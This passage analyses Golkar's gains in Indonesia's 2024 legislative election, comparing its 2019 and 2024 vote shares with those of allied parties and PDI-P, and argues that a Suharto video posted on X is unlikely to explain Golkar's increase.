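Golkar gained both votes and seats in 2024. It had won 17,229,789 votes, or 12.31 per cent, in 2019 (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Jokowi-Ma’ruf Wins Election*, 2019). In the final 2024 count, it won 23,208,488 of 151,793,293 valid votes, or 15.29 per cent (KPU, *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1204 Tahun 2024*, 2024). Its seats in the House of Representatives rose from 85 to 102 (Suhenda, *KPU announces House seats with PDI-P on top, Golkar in second*, 2024).

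Golkar gained almost three percentage points, more than any other party. The table compares Golkar with the three other House parties that backed Prabowo, and with PDI-P, which came first in both elections.

| Party | 2019 | 2024 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golkar | 12.31% | 15.29% | +2.98 |
| Gerindra | 12.57% | 13.22% | +0.65 |
| PAN | 6.84% | 7.24% | +0.40 |
| Democratic Party | 7.77% | 7.43% | −0.34 |
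| PDI-P | 19.33% | 16.72% | −2.61 |

Golkar, the party that used Suharto, improved far more than its allies, but this doesn't show that the video won votes, because the parties also differed in many other ways, including their candidates, money and local organisation. Because personal votes count, a party can gain ground by recruiting popular local figures, whatever its national advertising looks like. In VOI's *2024 Election Stages Completed, Golkar Secures 102 Parliamentary Seats*, a Golkar deputy chairperson linked the party's 17 extra seats to the leadership of its chairman, Airlangga Hartarto.

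Backing Prabowo may also have helped Golkar. He won the presidency with 58.58 per cent of the vote, according to *Results of the 2024 National Vote* (Sanur, 2024). But backing him cannot fully explain Golkar's result, because the Democratic Party did the same and lost ground.

Some voters who admired Suharto also needed a new party. Berkarya, which his son Tommy founded, won 2,929,495 votes in 2019 but was not on the ballot in 2024. Golkar was an obvious choice for these voters with or without the video, although the official results cannot show which party they chose.

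The size of Golkar's gain also makes it hard to credit to the video. If Golkar had kept its 2019 share, it would have received about 18.7 million votes in 2024, when more valid votes were cast. It won about 4.5 million more than that. For the X post alone to explain the difference, nearly every one of its 4.7 million views would have to come from a different voter who switched to Golkar because of it. The video could still have won a smaller number of votes, on X or elsewhere, or lost some among people it offended, without changing the national totals much.
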